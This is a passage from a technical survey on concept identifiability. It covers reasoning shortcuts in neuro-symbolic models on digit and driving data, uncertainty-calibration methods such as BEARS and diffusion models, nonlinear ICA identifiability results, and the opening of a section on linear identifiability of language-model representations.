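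A model that stops further from the optimum can learn the wrong concepts and rule even on a task without joint shortcuts. The concept bottleneck model in the table includes a small entropy term that helps it fit the data. Without this term, it still scored 0.98 on the labels for addition, but only 0.74 on the concepts and 0.37 on the rule, and its average loss was 0.26 instead of 0.11. When Bortolotti and colleagues gave this weaker version full supervision for 20% of the digit pairs, its label score was 0.94, but its concept score fell to 0.48 and its rule score to 0.02. This may be because the inference layer receives probabilities rather than a definite digit, so the extractor can pass on information through the exact probabilities.

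The theorem gives no bound for such cases, and the error bounds of Wang and colleagues assume a known rule.

In realistic tasks, the main obstacle is the number of possible concept combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues also tested two models on BDD-OIA, a data set of real driving scenes with 21 binary concepts and four possible actions. The concepts allow 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations, but the training set has fewer than 16,000 images. More than 99% of the combinations are therefore missing from training, and an unrestricted inference layer could give them any label. A simpler layer could fill in the missing labels if the true rule is simple in the same way. Bortolotti and colleagues mention concurrent work by Goyal and colleagues, who prove that a variant of the concept bottleneck model with a sparsity penalty can recover the intended concepts.

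Neither model fitted the driving data well. DeepProbLog, which was given the rule, scored 0.69 on the labels and 0.44 on the concepts, with a collapse of 0.88. The concept bottleneck model scored 0.62 on the labels, 0.43 on the concepts and 0.42 on the rule, with a collapse of 0.06. Bortolotti and colleagues suspect the bottleneck model's collapse was low because training had stopped far from the optimum, so a better fit to the labels might have made the concepts worse.

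## Red lights and pedestrians: driving labels that leave concepts open

In the digit tasks, every digit had its own image, and the designer chose which pairs to include in training. Neither is true of driving data. BDD-OIA, the data set of real driving scenes, has four labels, which indicate whether the car can move forward, has to stop, can turn left and can turn right. Its 21 concepts include obstacles and a clear road. The rule links the concepts to the actions and also requires consistency within each group. For example, a car that has to stop cannot move forward, and the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle.

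In the tutorial, Marconato and colleagues use a simplified version with three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) and one label, which indicates whether the car may proceed. Suppose it may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. With the concepts in that order, (1, 0, 0) means "go" and the other seven vectors mean "stop". If one network reads the whole frame and all eight combinations occur in training, a label shared by n concept vectors again contributes a factor of nⁿ, which gives

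1¹ × 7⁷ = 823,543

concept maps that fit every label. One of them outputs (0, 0, 0) for every scene in which the car has to stop. It never reports a red light or a pedestrian, yet the car always stops when it should.

### One frame contains every object

With a separate extractor for each concept, only the intended map would fit the labels, for the same reason as under "or". The "go" label of (1, 0, 0) determines one value of each concept, and the labels of the three scenes that differ from it in a single concept determine the other value.

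But this argument requires the prediction for "red light" to depend only on whether there is a red light, and a dashcam frame shows lights and pedestrians together. Using a different network for each concept doesn't help, because the red-light network still receives the pedestrian's pixels and can learn to respond to them. One could crop the frame first, but the cropping program would have to locate the traffic lights, which is much of what the extractor has to learn.

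In 2023, Marconato and colleagues measured how processing each digit separately affects whether models learn shortcuts. They trained models on the sums of all hundred pairs of digits and kept 30 models per method that fitted the labels almost perfectly. None of the models that processed the digits separately had learned a shortcut, but without separate processing, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the Semantic Loss models and all of the Logic Tensor Networks had.

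### A rule against red and green together

An engineer might add the rule that red and green lights never appear together. Real frames can show both, so the concepts would have to refer to the light for the car's own lane. The rule leaves six concept vectors, five of which mean "stop", and reduces the number of fitting maps to 5⁵ = 3,125.

The new rule also breaks the symmetry between red lights and pedestrians. An extractor could previously swap the two concepts everywhere, but doing so would now mean describing a scene with a pedestrian and a green light as one with both a red and a green light, which the rule forbids. But the extractor that outputs (0, 0, 0) for every stop scene still fits.

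For a separate extractor, two maps instead of one fit the labels when the data obey this rule. Every red light comes without a green light, and the missing green light is already a reason to stop. An extractor that identifies green lights and pedestrians correctly but never detects a red light therefore fits every label. The scene (1, 1, 0) would have ruled out this extractor, but it no longer occurs.

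### Measured concept quality on BDD-OIA

The 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues used the full data set with all 21 concepts. They chose DeepProbLog because it was the only one of their three methods that guarantees that predictions obey the rule. The scores below are F1 scores from 0 to 100, averaged over the four labels or the 21 concepts.

| Model | Concept labels | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
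|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | no | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy term | no | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog | yes | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy term | yes | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels only, rule applied afterwards | yes | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Linear layer on the concepts plus extra unsupervised ones | yes | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score by 21 points and lowered its label score by three. Choosing among the DeepProbLog models by label score would therefore mean picking one with poor concepts. The extractor trained only on concept labels had the lowest label score. A plausible reason is that its mistakes in recognising objects carry through the rule to the labels, whereas a model trained on the labels can use a concept for whatever helps to predict the action.

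Without concept labels, the networks often collapsed. For certain actions, DeepProbLog gave the same concept vector to every scene, whatever its true concepts.

Even with full concept labels, no model scored much above 60, so a score of 39 is better judged against 60 than against 100. The annotations are part of the problem. In many frames where the car can turn left, the annotators marked the concepts needed to conclude this as absent, and all the DeepProbLog models learned to predict them as absent.

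Later papers report different F1 scores for DeepProbLog trained without concept labels. Its concept F1 is about 34 in a 2024 paper and 10 in a 2025 one, and Bortolotti and colleagues measured 44. Its label F1 ranges from 64 to 72. The scores vary too much to compare across papers, but within each paper concept F1 is far below label F1.

### The ambulance

This becomes a problem when someone reuses the extractor. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an autonomous ambulance that uses the concepts the car learned. Unlike the car, the ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency, as long as no pedestrian is on the road.

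Suppose the extractor classifies pedestrians as red lights, which is harmless under the car's rule. In an emergency, the ambulance would detect a red light but no pedestrian, and drive into the person. If the extractor instead classified red lights as pedestrians, the ambulance would stop at every red light, which is safer but defeats the purpose of the exception. Both extractors have perfect label accuracy on the car's task, so no test on that task can distinguish them.

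A formal check can also miss the error. Engineers can use verification software to prove statements such as "the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian". Marconato and colleagues point out in their tutorial that these tools rely on the model's own concept of a pedestrian. If that concept never applies to real pedestrians, the proof can hold even if the vehicle doesn't stop for them.

### What to predict when the labels cannot decide

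Since the labels can't rule out either extractor, a model could at least indicate uncertainty. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as a goal in itself. The model should be confident about concepts that the labels determine and unsure about the others, without losing label accuracy or requiring costly annotation.

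To know where doubt is appropriate, one needs the set of concept vectors that remain open for a given scene. Van Krieken and colleagues call it the confusion set. If A is a set of concept maps that fit the labels, the confusion set of a true vector g is

V(g) = {α(g) : α ∈ A}.

The confusion set V(g) contains every vector that some map in A assigns to g. For example, the shorter rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" has vectors of the form (red, pedestrian), and we assume A contains all fitting maps. For an unrestricted extractor, V(1, 0) contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), while V(0, 0) contains only (0, 0). For a separate extractor trained on all four combinations, every confusion set contains only the true vector, so a confusion set can be much smaller than the set of all vectors with the right label.

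BEARS proposes choosing, among all models that predict the labels perfectly, the one with the highest entropy over concepts given g. Suppose one map that fits the labels classifies every pedestrian and every red light as a red light, and another classifies both as pedestrians. For a pedestrian or a red light, an equal mixture of the two maps gives each concept probability 0.5, but it stays certain about green lights, which both maps classify correctly. The mixture still can't distinguish pedestrians from red lights, but its uncertainty lets a user see which concepts not to trust.

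### Why independent predictions cannot express this doubt

Most neuro-symbolic models predict each concept independently given the input. Let p be the predicted probability of a red light and q that of a pedestrian. Under the rule "red or pedestrian", the model gives "stop" the probability

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

When the correct label is "stop", a perfect fit requires this to equal 1, so (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0. Then p = 1 or q = 1, which means the model must be certain of at least one concept.

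The model may leave the other concept open. With p = 1 and q = 0.5, the red light is certain and the pedestrian has an even chance of being present. But the model cannot represent certainty that at least one is present while leaving open which one it is. If p = q = 0.5, "stop" has a probability of only 0.75, because there is a 0.25 probability that neither is present. Accepting an almost perfect fit changes little. If "stop" is to have a probability of 0.99 and p equals q, both must be 0.9, and the model then gives a probability of 0.81 to a red light and a pedestrian at once.

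Van Krieken and colleagues prove more generally that an independent model can give positive probability to every map in A and still fit the labels only if, in each confusion set, some concepts are fixed and the others occur in all combinations. The set {(1, 0), (1, 1)} has this form, but {(1, 0), (0, 1)} does not, since both concepts vary and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are missing. The model can represent every possible weighting of the maps only if each confusion set contains a single vector or two vectors that differ in exactly one concept. In tasks that meet these conditions, the labels fully determine some concepts and carry no information about the rest. Van Krieken and colleagues consider such tasks of little practical interest.

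The same limitation matters when invertibility fails. If the traffic ahead has stopped but a truck hides both the traffic light and the crossing, even a perfect observer would know only that there is a red light, a pedestrian or both. The two concepts are therefore dependent in the correct distribution, and no independent model can match it.

Faronius and Dos Martires argued in 2025 that independence is not a problem in practice. In their test, each of two images shows a 0 or a 1, and the label is negative only if both show a 1. An independent model learns the digits well, while a network with one output for each combination learns them poorly. Van Krieken and colleagues replied that this task has no shortcuts when the model reads the images separately, so there is no uncertainty to represent. They reproduced the result, with 99.9% concept accuracy for the independent model. On exclusive-or,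 the independent model either recovered the digits or swapped them in individual runs, and was highly confident in both cases. Its average concept accuracy was 45%.

Their experiments also show how hard it is to calibrate a model's uncertainty. They tried an autoregressive model, which uses its prediction for the first digit when predicting the second. When trained on the ordinary likelihood, it recognised the digits in the shortcut-free task but was as overconfident as the independent model on exclusive-or. When trained to spread its probability evenly over all vectors with the right label, it was much better calibrated on exclusive-or, but its concept accuracy on the shortcut-free task fell to 89%. The even target gives probability to vectors that the training set as a whole rules out, so it trains the model to be uncertain about concepts it could have learned.

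### Ensembles: BEARS

BEARS avoids the restriction on independent models by averaging several of them. If one extractor assigns probability 1 to (1, 0) and another assigns probability 1 to (0, 1), both predict "stop" with certainty, and so does their average. The average assigns each vector probability 0.5, which no single independent model could do.

Training adds one extractor at a time. Extractor t maximises

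log-likelihood + γ₁ · KL(p_t ‖ average of p₁, …, p_t) + γ₂ · H(p_t),

where p_t is its concept distribution. The first term rewards correct labels, the second rewards concepts that differ from those of the ensemble so far, and the third rewards uncertainty within the extractor itself. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ need tuning.

In theory, the best mixture may need as many extractors as there are fitting maps, which would be impractical with 823,543 maps. Marconato and colleagues found that five to ten extractors were enough for a large improvement, though training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors.

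The improvement was measured by the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced this error from 0.84 to 0.58 for all concepts jointly, and from 0.75 to 0.14 for the concepts behind "forward" and "stop". An ordinary ensemble, whose diversity term does not use the rule, reduced the two errors only to 0.79 and 0.62. The joint error of 0.58 is still large, so the model remained far too confident about complete descriptions of a scene.

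BEARS can also overestimate uncertainty. On MNIST-Half, which has the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, it assigned high uncertainty to every digit except 0. Marconato and colleagues regard this uncertainty as correct, but if one shared extractor processes both images, the sum 0 + 1 = 1 determines the digit 1 as well.

### Diffusion models

An ensemble can represent only as many alternatives as it has members. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) uses a single network and models dependencies between concepts by predicting them in several steps. All concepts start hidden. The network predicts them independently, the procedure reveals some of the predictions, and the network then predicts the remaining concepts given those revealed.

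In the driving example, the first step might reveal "red light" with probability 0.5 and "no red light" otherwise. The network can then predict a pedestrian with certainty after "no red light" and no pedestrian after "red light". Each step treats the hidden concepts as independent, but the result is always (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the car always stops. To predict a label, the model draws many concept vectors this way, applies the rule to each and takes the most frequent answer.

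The model isn't given the true concepts during training, so it samples concept vectors that agree with the label, hides parts of them and learns to predict the hidden parts. Another term rewards correct labels, and an entropy term encourages variety among the samples. Van Krieken and colleagues tried two versions of the entropy term, one measuring variety over all concept vectors and the other only over those that agree with the label.

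| | DeepProbLog | BEARS | Diffusion, entropy over all vectors | Diffusion, entropy over agreeing vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half: concept accuracy | 42.8 | 43.3 | 79.4 | 71.2 |
| MNIST-Half: calibration error | 69.4 | 36.8 | 37.9 | 4.6 |
| BDD-OIA: label F1 | 63.7 | 60.8 | 61.7 | – |
| BDD-OIA: concept F1 | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 | – |
| BDD-OIA: calibration error | 38.9 | 16.0 | 18.9 | – |

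All values are percentages. On the digits, the second entropy term made the diffusion model far better calibrated than BEARS. The labels do not explain its higher concept accuracy. They fit several readings of 2, 3 and 4 equally well, so something else in the training must favour the right one.

On the driving data, diffusion and BEARS perform similarly. Both more than halve DeepProbLog's calibration error and lose two or three points on the labels. Diffusion's main advantage is that it scales to larger problems. It also found shortest paths with 97% accuracy on maps of 900 cells, each with one of five possible costs. Van Krieken and colleagues note that BEARS depends on exact computations with the rule, which are difficult at this size.

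### Averaging over symmetries

If the rule itself shows which concepts are interchangeable, training may not be needed to produce the doubt. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, take a trained model and average its output over the symmetries of the rule. The title refers to a branch of logic that keeps track of the ways in which objects can be identified with each other, but the method itself needs only elementary group theory. Let G be the group of one-to-one relabellings σ of the concept vectors that leave every label unchanged. The new prediction is

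p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) · Σ_σ p(σ⁻¹(c) | x).

The orbit of a vector is the set of vectors that these relabellings can turn it into. Averaging spreads probability evenly within each orbit. Since all vectors in an orbit have the same label, the label probabilities do not change.

For "red or pedestrian", swapping the two concepts is a symmetry. If the trained model outputs (1, 0) with certainty, averaging this output with its swapped version gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) probability 0.5 each. The swap leaves (1, 1) unchanged. If G instead contains all six permutations of the three stop vectors, each vector gets probability one third. The result therefore depends on which relabellings one considers possible, just as the number of shortcuts depends on the family of extractors.

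Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tested the method on images of the digits 0 to 5. The labels identify 0 but do not distinguish 1 from 2, or 3, 4 and 5 from one another. For digits 1 to 5, averaging reduced the calibration error from 0.588 to 0.013. The diffusion model reached 0.049 with the same number of training epochs and 0.021 with ten times as many, and BEARS reached 0.102. Label accuracy was above 99% in all these cases. Averaging had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the correct symmetry group, while BEARS and the diffusion model had to learn their uncertainty during training.

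The method also misses shortcuts that do not come from a symmetry. On MNIST-Half, where every shortcut merges two digits, the only relabelling to average over is the identity, so averaging leaves the original model unchanged and just as overconfident. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf acknowledge that when the symmetry is only partial, an ensemble or a more expressive model has to represent the remaining uncertainty.

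### Doubt and identification

None of these remedies adds information about which concept is correct. A model that assigns a probability of one third to each of 3, 4 and 5 is well calibrated if its predictions are right a third of the time. BEARS and diffusion lowered the calibration error on BDD-OIA, but their concept F1 stayed below 20.

An even split is also not an estimate of how often a concept occurs. Suppose that nine out of ten stop scenes show only a red light and the tenth shows only a pedestrian. A model that averages over the swap reports a pedestrian with probability 0.5 in all ten. If it picks one of the two descriptions at random, it is right half the time, which matches the reported probability, so an error measure based on its top choice can be zero. But reading the 0.5 as the chance of a pedestrian would be badly misleading, because only one scene in ten has one.

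In the ambulance, a cautious controller could use that 0.5 to brake whenever it cannot rule out a pedestrian. But it would then also brake at every ordinary red light, making the emergency exception useless. To use the exception safely, the model needs information that distinguishes red lights from pedestrians.

A model's uncertainty about concepts can show where to look for that information. Marconato and colleagues tested this on patterns of coloured shapes. They trained DeepProbLog with concept labels for ten red squares, then requested labels for the objects for which the model's concept predictions were least certain. With BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 requests. Ordinary DeepProbLog levelled off at about 75%, no better than when the objects were chosen at random.

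## Continuous factors and a class label: identification when concepts are not discrete

Unlike the presence of a pedestrian in the street, the brightness of a scene and the size of an object vary continuously, so there is no finite list of concept maps to count. Researchers therefore start from a generator F, which turns a vector of real-valued factors z = (z₁, …, zₙ) into an input x = F(z). They usually assume that F is injective, so invertibility holds.

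### Rotations that leave the data unchanged

Suppose that brightness z₁ and size z₂, suitably scaled, are independent and standard normal. Their joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂², so it stays the same if we rotate every point around the origin. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the new factors

z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,

which are again independent and standard normal. A second generator that first undoes the rotation and then applies F produces exactly the same images from them. Both models fit the data perfectly, and in both of them the image determines its factors. But in the second model each factor is a mixture of brightness and size.

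The problem extends beyond normal distributions. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, point out that one can convert any independent continuous factors into normal ones, rotate them and convert them back. They also restate Hyvärinen and Pajunen's stronger 1999 theorem that any random vector can be transformed into independent standard normal components, one of which is a rescaled version of a variable chosen in advance. Applied to images, the theorem would make any single pixel a legitimate "independent factor".

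*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) cites Hyvärinen and Pajunen, as well as Locatello and colleagues, for the conclusion that neither nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) nor unsupervised disentanglement is generally identifiable without additional structure. Hyvärinen and Pajunen worked on ICA, which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues brought the same problem to the attention of researchers working on disentanglement, which tries to learn representations with one component per factor.

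One way to get identifiability is to restrict the generator. Classical ICA assumes that F is linear, and according to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026), any identifiability result in ICA needs some extra assumption like this. But images are not linear functions of brightness and size, so most later work keeps F general and adds a second observed variable, such as a class label.

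### A class label that changes the variances

Suppose each photo is labeled "highway" or "city". Brightness and size are independent within each class. Both have variance 1 in highway photos, but brightness has variance 4 in city photos.

If we rotate the factors by 45 degrees, their covariance in the city class is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Both new factors have variance 2.5, so their correlation is 0.6. They are no longer independent within the class, which rules out the rotated model. For a rotation by an angle θ, the covariance is 1.5 · sin 2θ. This is zero only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Those rotations at most swap the factors and flip their signs.

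The city class alone would not be enough to identify the factors. A model could divide brightness by 2, rotate the two factors, and multiply the first new factor by 2. In the city class, the results would still have variances 4 and 1 and no covariance, but in the highway class they would have a covariance of −0.75. The highway class therefore rules out this mixture, and the city class likewise rules out mixtures that the highway class alone would allow. For linear mixtures of two normal factors, two classes are enough if the ratio of the two variances differs between the classes.

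### The theorem on auxiliary variables

Nonlinear mixtures are harder to exclude. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, developed a general framework in which the second variable u can be a time index, the history of a time series or any other available information. Khemakhem and colleagues built on it. They assume that the factors are independent given u and that each has a density of the form

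p(zᵢ | u) ∝ Qᵢ(zᵢ) · exp( Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) · λᵢⱼ(u) ), with j running from 1 to k.

The functions Q and T are the same for every class, and only the numbers λ depend on u. For a normal factor with mean zero, T(z) = z² and λ = −1/(2σ²), so k = 1. If the mean also varies with u, T has two components, z and z², so k = 2.

The main condition requires nk + 1 values of u, from u₀ to uₙₖ, such that the nk difference vectors λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent. Two factors whose variances change therefore need three classes. Variances of (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) satisfy the condition, but (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9) don't, and in that case every rotation of the factors fits all three classes. Ten factors need 11 classes if only the variances change and 21 if the means change too.

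To see why this works, compare how likely the same input x is in two classes:

log p(x | uₗ) − log p(x | u₀) = Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) · (λᵢⱼ(uₗ) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)) + constant.

The terms for Q and for how F stretches space are the same in both classes, so they cancel when we subtract one class's log density from the other's. Any other model that fits the data must give the same differences. Since there are nk independent equations, we can solve them for T(z), which must equal the other model's values up to an invertible linear map and a shift.

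Khemakhem and colleagues give conditions under which this linear map only reorders the factors. If k is at least 2, some smoothness is enough. If k = 1, T must also be non-monotonic, as z² is. The learned factors then match the true ones up to their order and an invertible function of each factor. This is the continuous counterpart of the reordering and relabelling allowed when a model learns its own rule.

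An exception arises when the factors are normal and only their means differ between classes. Here T(z) = z, which is monotonic. If the factors have unit variance in every class, we can rotate them together with all the class means, and they remain independent within every class. We therefore cannot use the labels to rule out the rotation, however many classes there are.

Khemakhem and colleagues simulated data with five factors and 40 classes, with 1,000 samples per class. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate inputs from latent factors, and gave it the class label. The average correlation between the learned factors and their matched true factors was above 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement did not recover the factors. The theorem covers only unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent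 Component Analysis* (2026) notes that practitioners cannot use it to work out how many samples they need.

### What a classifier learns from overlapping classes

A good classifier estimates the same differences in log-probability that the proof uses, so ordinary training on class labels might recover the factors without any model of how the images arise. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind.

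One identification result assumes that the factors z lie on a unit sphere and that each class c forms a cluster around a centre v_c, with density proportional to exp(κ⟨v_c, z⟩). Here ⟨·,·⟩ is the scalar product, and a larger κ makes every cluster tighter. The generator, which maps z to the observation x, is injective. The classifier consists of an extractor f followed by a linear layer with one weight vector w_c per class. If the classes are equally frequent, the true log-odds between classes c and c′ are κ⟨v_c − v_c′, z⟩. The classifier's log-odds are β⟨w_c − w_c′, f(x)⟩, where β is a learned scale. Minimising the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-likelihood of the labels, makes the two equal. If the differences between the centres also span the whole d-dimensional space, which takes at least d + 1 classes, f(x) must be a linear function of z.

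Recovering the factors only up to a linear map is a weaker result than the one for changing variances. The clusters are all equally tight and differ only in their centres, so this resembles the exception for normal factors with shifting means. A user can compute brightness as a weighted sum of the outputs, but no single output has to represent it, and finding the weights requires some images with known brightness.

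Reizinger and colleagues trained classifiers on the class labels of simulated data. They then fitted a linear function from the learned representation to the true factors and measured how much of the factors' variance it explained.

| Factors | Classes | Distribution within a class | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 97.5% |
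| 20 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace | 85.4% |

The drop at κ = 50 makes sense if the classifier learns the factors from the uncertainty in its predictions. Tight clusters overlap little, so the classifier can give one class a probability near 1 for most inputs, and its loss then barely depends on the exact odds.

For the same reason, high accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that a network has separated the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues constructed a time series in which one observed variable had a very different mean in each segment. A network trained to recognise the segments reached high accuracy from that variable alone, without separating the factors. Their autoencoder, which has to model the whole input, still recovered the factors.

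Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify objects in rendered and photographed scenes, then tried to predict other factors linearly from the representation. On dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, the predicted and true positions had a correlation of 0.99, but predicting from raw pixels already gave 0.92. The theorem cannot explain the result, because every shape in dSprites occurs equally often in every position, so the class label doesn't change the distribution of positions. The network probably kept information that its task did not require. In photographs of real objects, the correlation for one position coordinate was 0.71 with the representation and 0.44 with raw pixels. These tests show that classifiers often preserve such factors, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

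### Many tasks that each use few factors

A linear map can still mix all the factors. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) remove this mixing in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* by training on many tasks that each depend on only a few factors.

Suppose one task is to predict brightness and another is to predict size. With the true factors, each task needs one component of the representation. After the 45-degree rotation, each needs two, because z₁ = (z₁′ + z₂′)/√2 and z₂ = (z₂′ − z₁′)/√2. Without a limit on the number of components, both representations give identical predictions, so label accuracy cannot distinguish them. If each task may use only as many components as the number of true factors it depends on, here one, the rotated representation can no longer fit the labels.

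In the theorem, all tasks share one extractor, and each has its own linear predictor. The learner sees infinitely many tasks and must fit them all with predictors as sparse as the true ones. The extractor then recovers the factors up to order and scale, provided the factors and tasks vary enough. Two of the conditions matter most:

- For every factor, the tasks that don't use it must together use all the others. If brightness and size always appear in the same tasks, a model can mix them without using more components.
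- The weights within a task must vary freely. If every task that uses brightness and size depends only on their sum, a model can store the sum as a single component.

The factors need not be independent, unlike in ICA. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on images of simple 3D scenes, with labels that were noisy weighted sums of a few factors. Their method still recovered the factors when they were strongly correlated, while linear ICA applied to the learned representation did much worse. However, the result depended on the strength of the sparsity penalty. They left open how to choose it, and accuracy on held-out data does not help because a representation that mixes the factors can predict just as well.

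In *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, Fumero and colleagues (2023) also seek features that are sparse within a task and shared between tasks.

### Classes that involve only some concepts

The same idea works with classes in place of tasks. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, don't assume a particular family of distributions. They use only the pattern of which classes affect which concepts. One of their examples has three concepts and four classes, where a 1 means that the class affects the concept:

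| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Class 3 affects every concept except z₁, class 1 every concept except z₂, and class 4 every concept except z₃. This satisfies their condition of structural diversity, which requires that, for each concept, some set of classes together affects all the other concepts but not that one, and at least one other class affects it. This condition is essentially the covering condition of Lachapelle and colleagues. These three classes are enough here, whereas the usual condition for changing means and variances would require 2 × 3 + 1 = 7.

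The learned model recovers each class-dependent concept, up to order and an invertible function, if this condition and some technical ones hold, the concepts are independent given the classes, and the learned model uses no more links between classes and concepts than the true model does. The proof differentiates the concepts with respect to the class variables, treating those variables as real numbers. In the experiments they are zeros and ones, so the theorem matches practice less closely than the general wording suggests.

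Zheng and colleagues also show that, even when structural diversity fails, for any two classes the model can still separate the concepts that only one involves from all the concepts of the other. If every dog breed in a data set both barks and has fur, comparing breeds cannot separate the two traits, but comparing dogs with another animal might. Zheng and colleagues contrast this result with guarantees that require assumptions to hold for all concepts at once, including those of Taeb and colleagues (2022), *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*.

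### Recovering only the concepts of interest

These results all aim to recover every factor, or at least every factor that the label affects. But a photo may have thousands of factors, of which a user needs only five. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines a simple concept as a direction a in the space of factors. The concept's value for an input with factors z is the scalar product ⟨a, z⟩.

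Their data consist of a base set, such as photos of all kinds of objects, and several filtered sets, such as photos of dark red objects. The filter is noisy. If it selects for the value b, the factors in the filtered set have the density

p_filtered(z) ∝ p(z) · q(b − ⟨a, z⟩),

where q is the density of the noise. The base density p can be almost anything, and the factors need not be independent. Comparing the two sets shows why. In the ratio of their densities p cancels, which leaves a function of ⟨a, z⟩ alone. With normal noise, for example, the log-ratio is a constant minus a multiple of (b − ⟨a, z⟩)², so it reveals how far an image is from the selected value.

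Rajendran and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, identifying n such concepts requires only n + 2 data sets. Earlier results typically require about as many data sets as there are factors. Five concepts among 1,000 factors would therefore need seven data sets instead of roughly a thousand. The model recovers the concepts' values up to order, scale and a shift, and learns nothing definite about the other directions.

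This saving requires someone who can filter examples by the concept. A set of dark red objects contains much more direct information about colour than a label such as "city", so the method is closer to weak concept supervision than to learning from labels alone.

A user of any of these methods still has to work out which learned factor corresponds to which concept. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) treats this as a separate step. It uses a few concept labels to estimate the order of the factors and the function that maps each factor to its concept. One of its two estimators has a finite-sample guarantee.

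### Invertibility without determinism

| Result | Assumption about the factors | What has to vary | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | independent within each class | distributions across nk + 1 classes | order, a function of each factor |
| Reizinger and colleagues | equally tight clusters on a sphere | cluster centres, in all directions | a linear map |
| Lachapelle and colleagues | may be dependent | sets of factors used by the tasks | order, scale |
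| Zheng and colleagues | independent within each class | sets of concepts affected by the classes | order, a function of each concept |
| Rajendran and colleagues | may be dependent | filters on the concepts | order, scale, shift |

All five rely on some form of invertibility. Lachapelle and colleagues assume a true extractor that computes the factors from the input, which is the condition g = f*(x) from the discrete case. They describe their map between inputs and factors as not necessarily invertible, meaning that the factors need not determine the input.

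The theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues also allows noise, with x = F(z) + ε, so an input may not determine its factors exactly. The data can still identify the model and, for each input, the distribution over its possible factors. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) makes a similar distinction for noisy linear mixtures, where identifying how the sources mix does not mean that one can recover the sources behind a particular observation. The theorem does not apply when the observations are discrete. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that it did, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

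Determinism plays almost the opposite role here. In the digit and driving tasks, a label that followed strictly from the concepts made it possible to rule out wrong concept maps. For changing variances and for clusters on a sphere, the same factor values must be possible in several classes, because the information lies in how much more likely they are in one class than in another. If the label were instead "bright" whenever z₁ is positive and "dark" otherwise, the best classifier would be certain about every image, and its output would give only the sign of z₁, not its size.

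## Predicting the next token: what can be identified in a language model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Most texts can continue in several ways, so the relative odds of different tokens carry information, as they did for the overlapping classes in the previous section. But training doesn't specify which concepts the model should use. The natural place to look for them is the vector that the network computes just before its output.

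### Two models with the same predictions

Let x be the context and y the next token. The network turns x into a vector f(x) with m coordinates, its representation of the context, and stores a vector g(y) for every token. It then predicts

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

The products f(x)·g(y) are the logits. The function f corresponds to the extractor, but it outputs m real numbers instead of probabilities for named concepts.

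Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such models make the same predictions for every context, an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other. The proof compares the probabilities of two tokens, y and y₀. The denominator cancels, which leaves

(g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x).

A second model, with f′ and g′, has the same right-hand side. Now choose m pairs of tokens, and let the differences between their vectors be the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then

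L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x), and therefore f′(x) = A f(x) with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

Neither L nor L′ depends on x, so the same matrix A works for every context.

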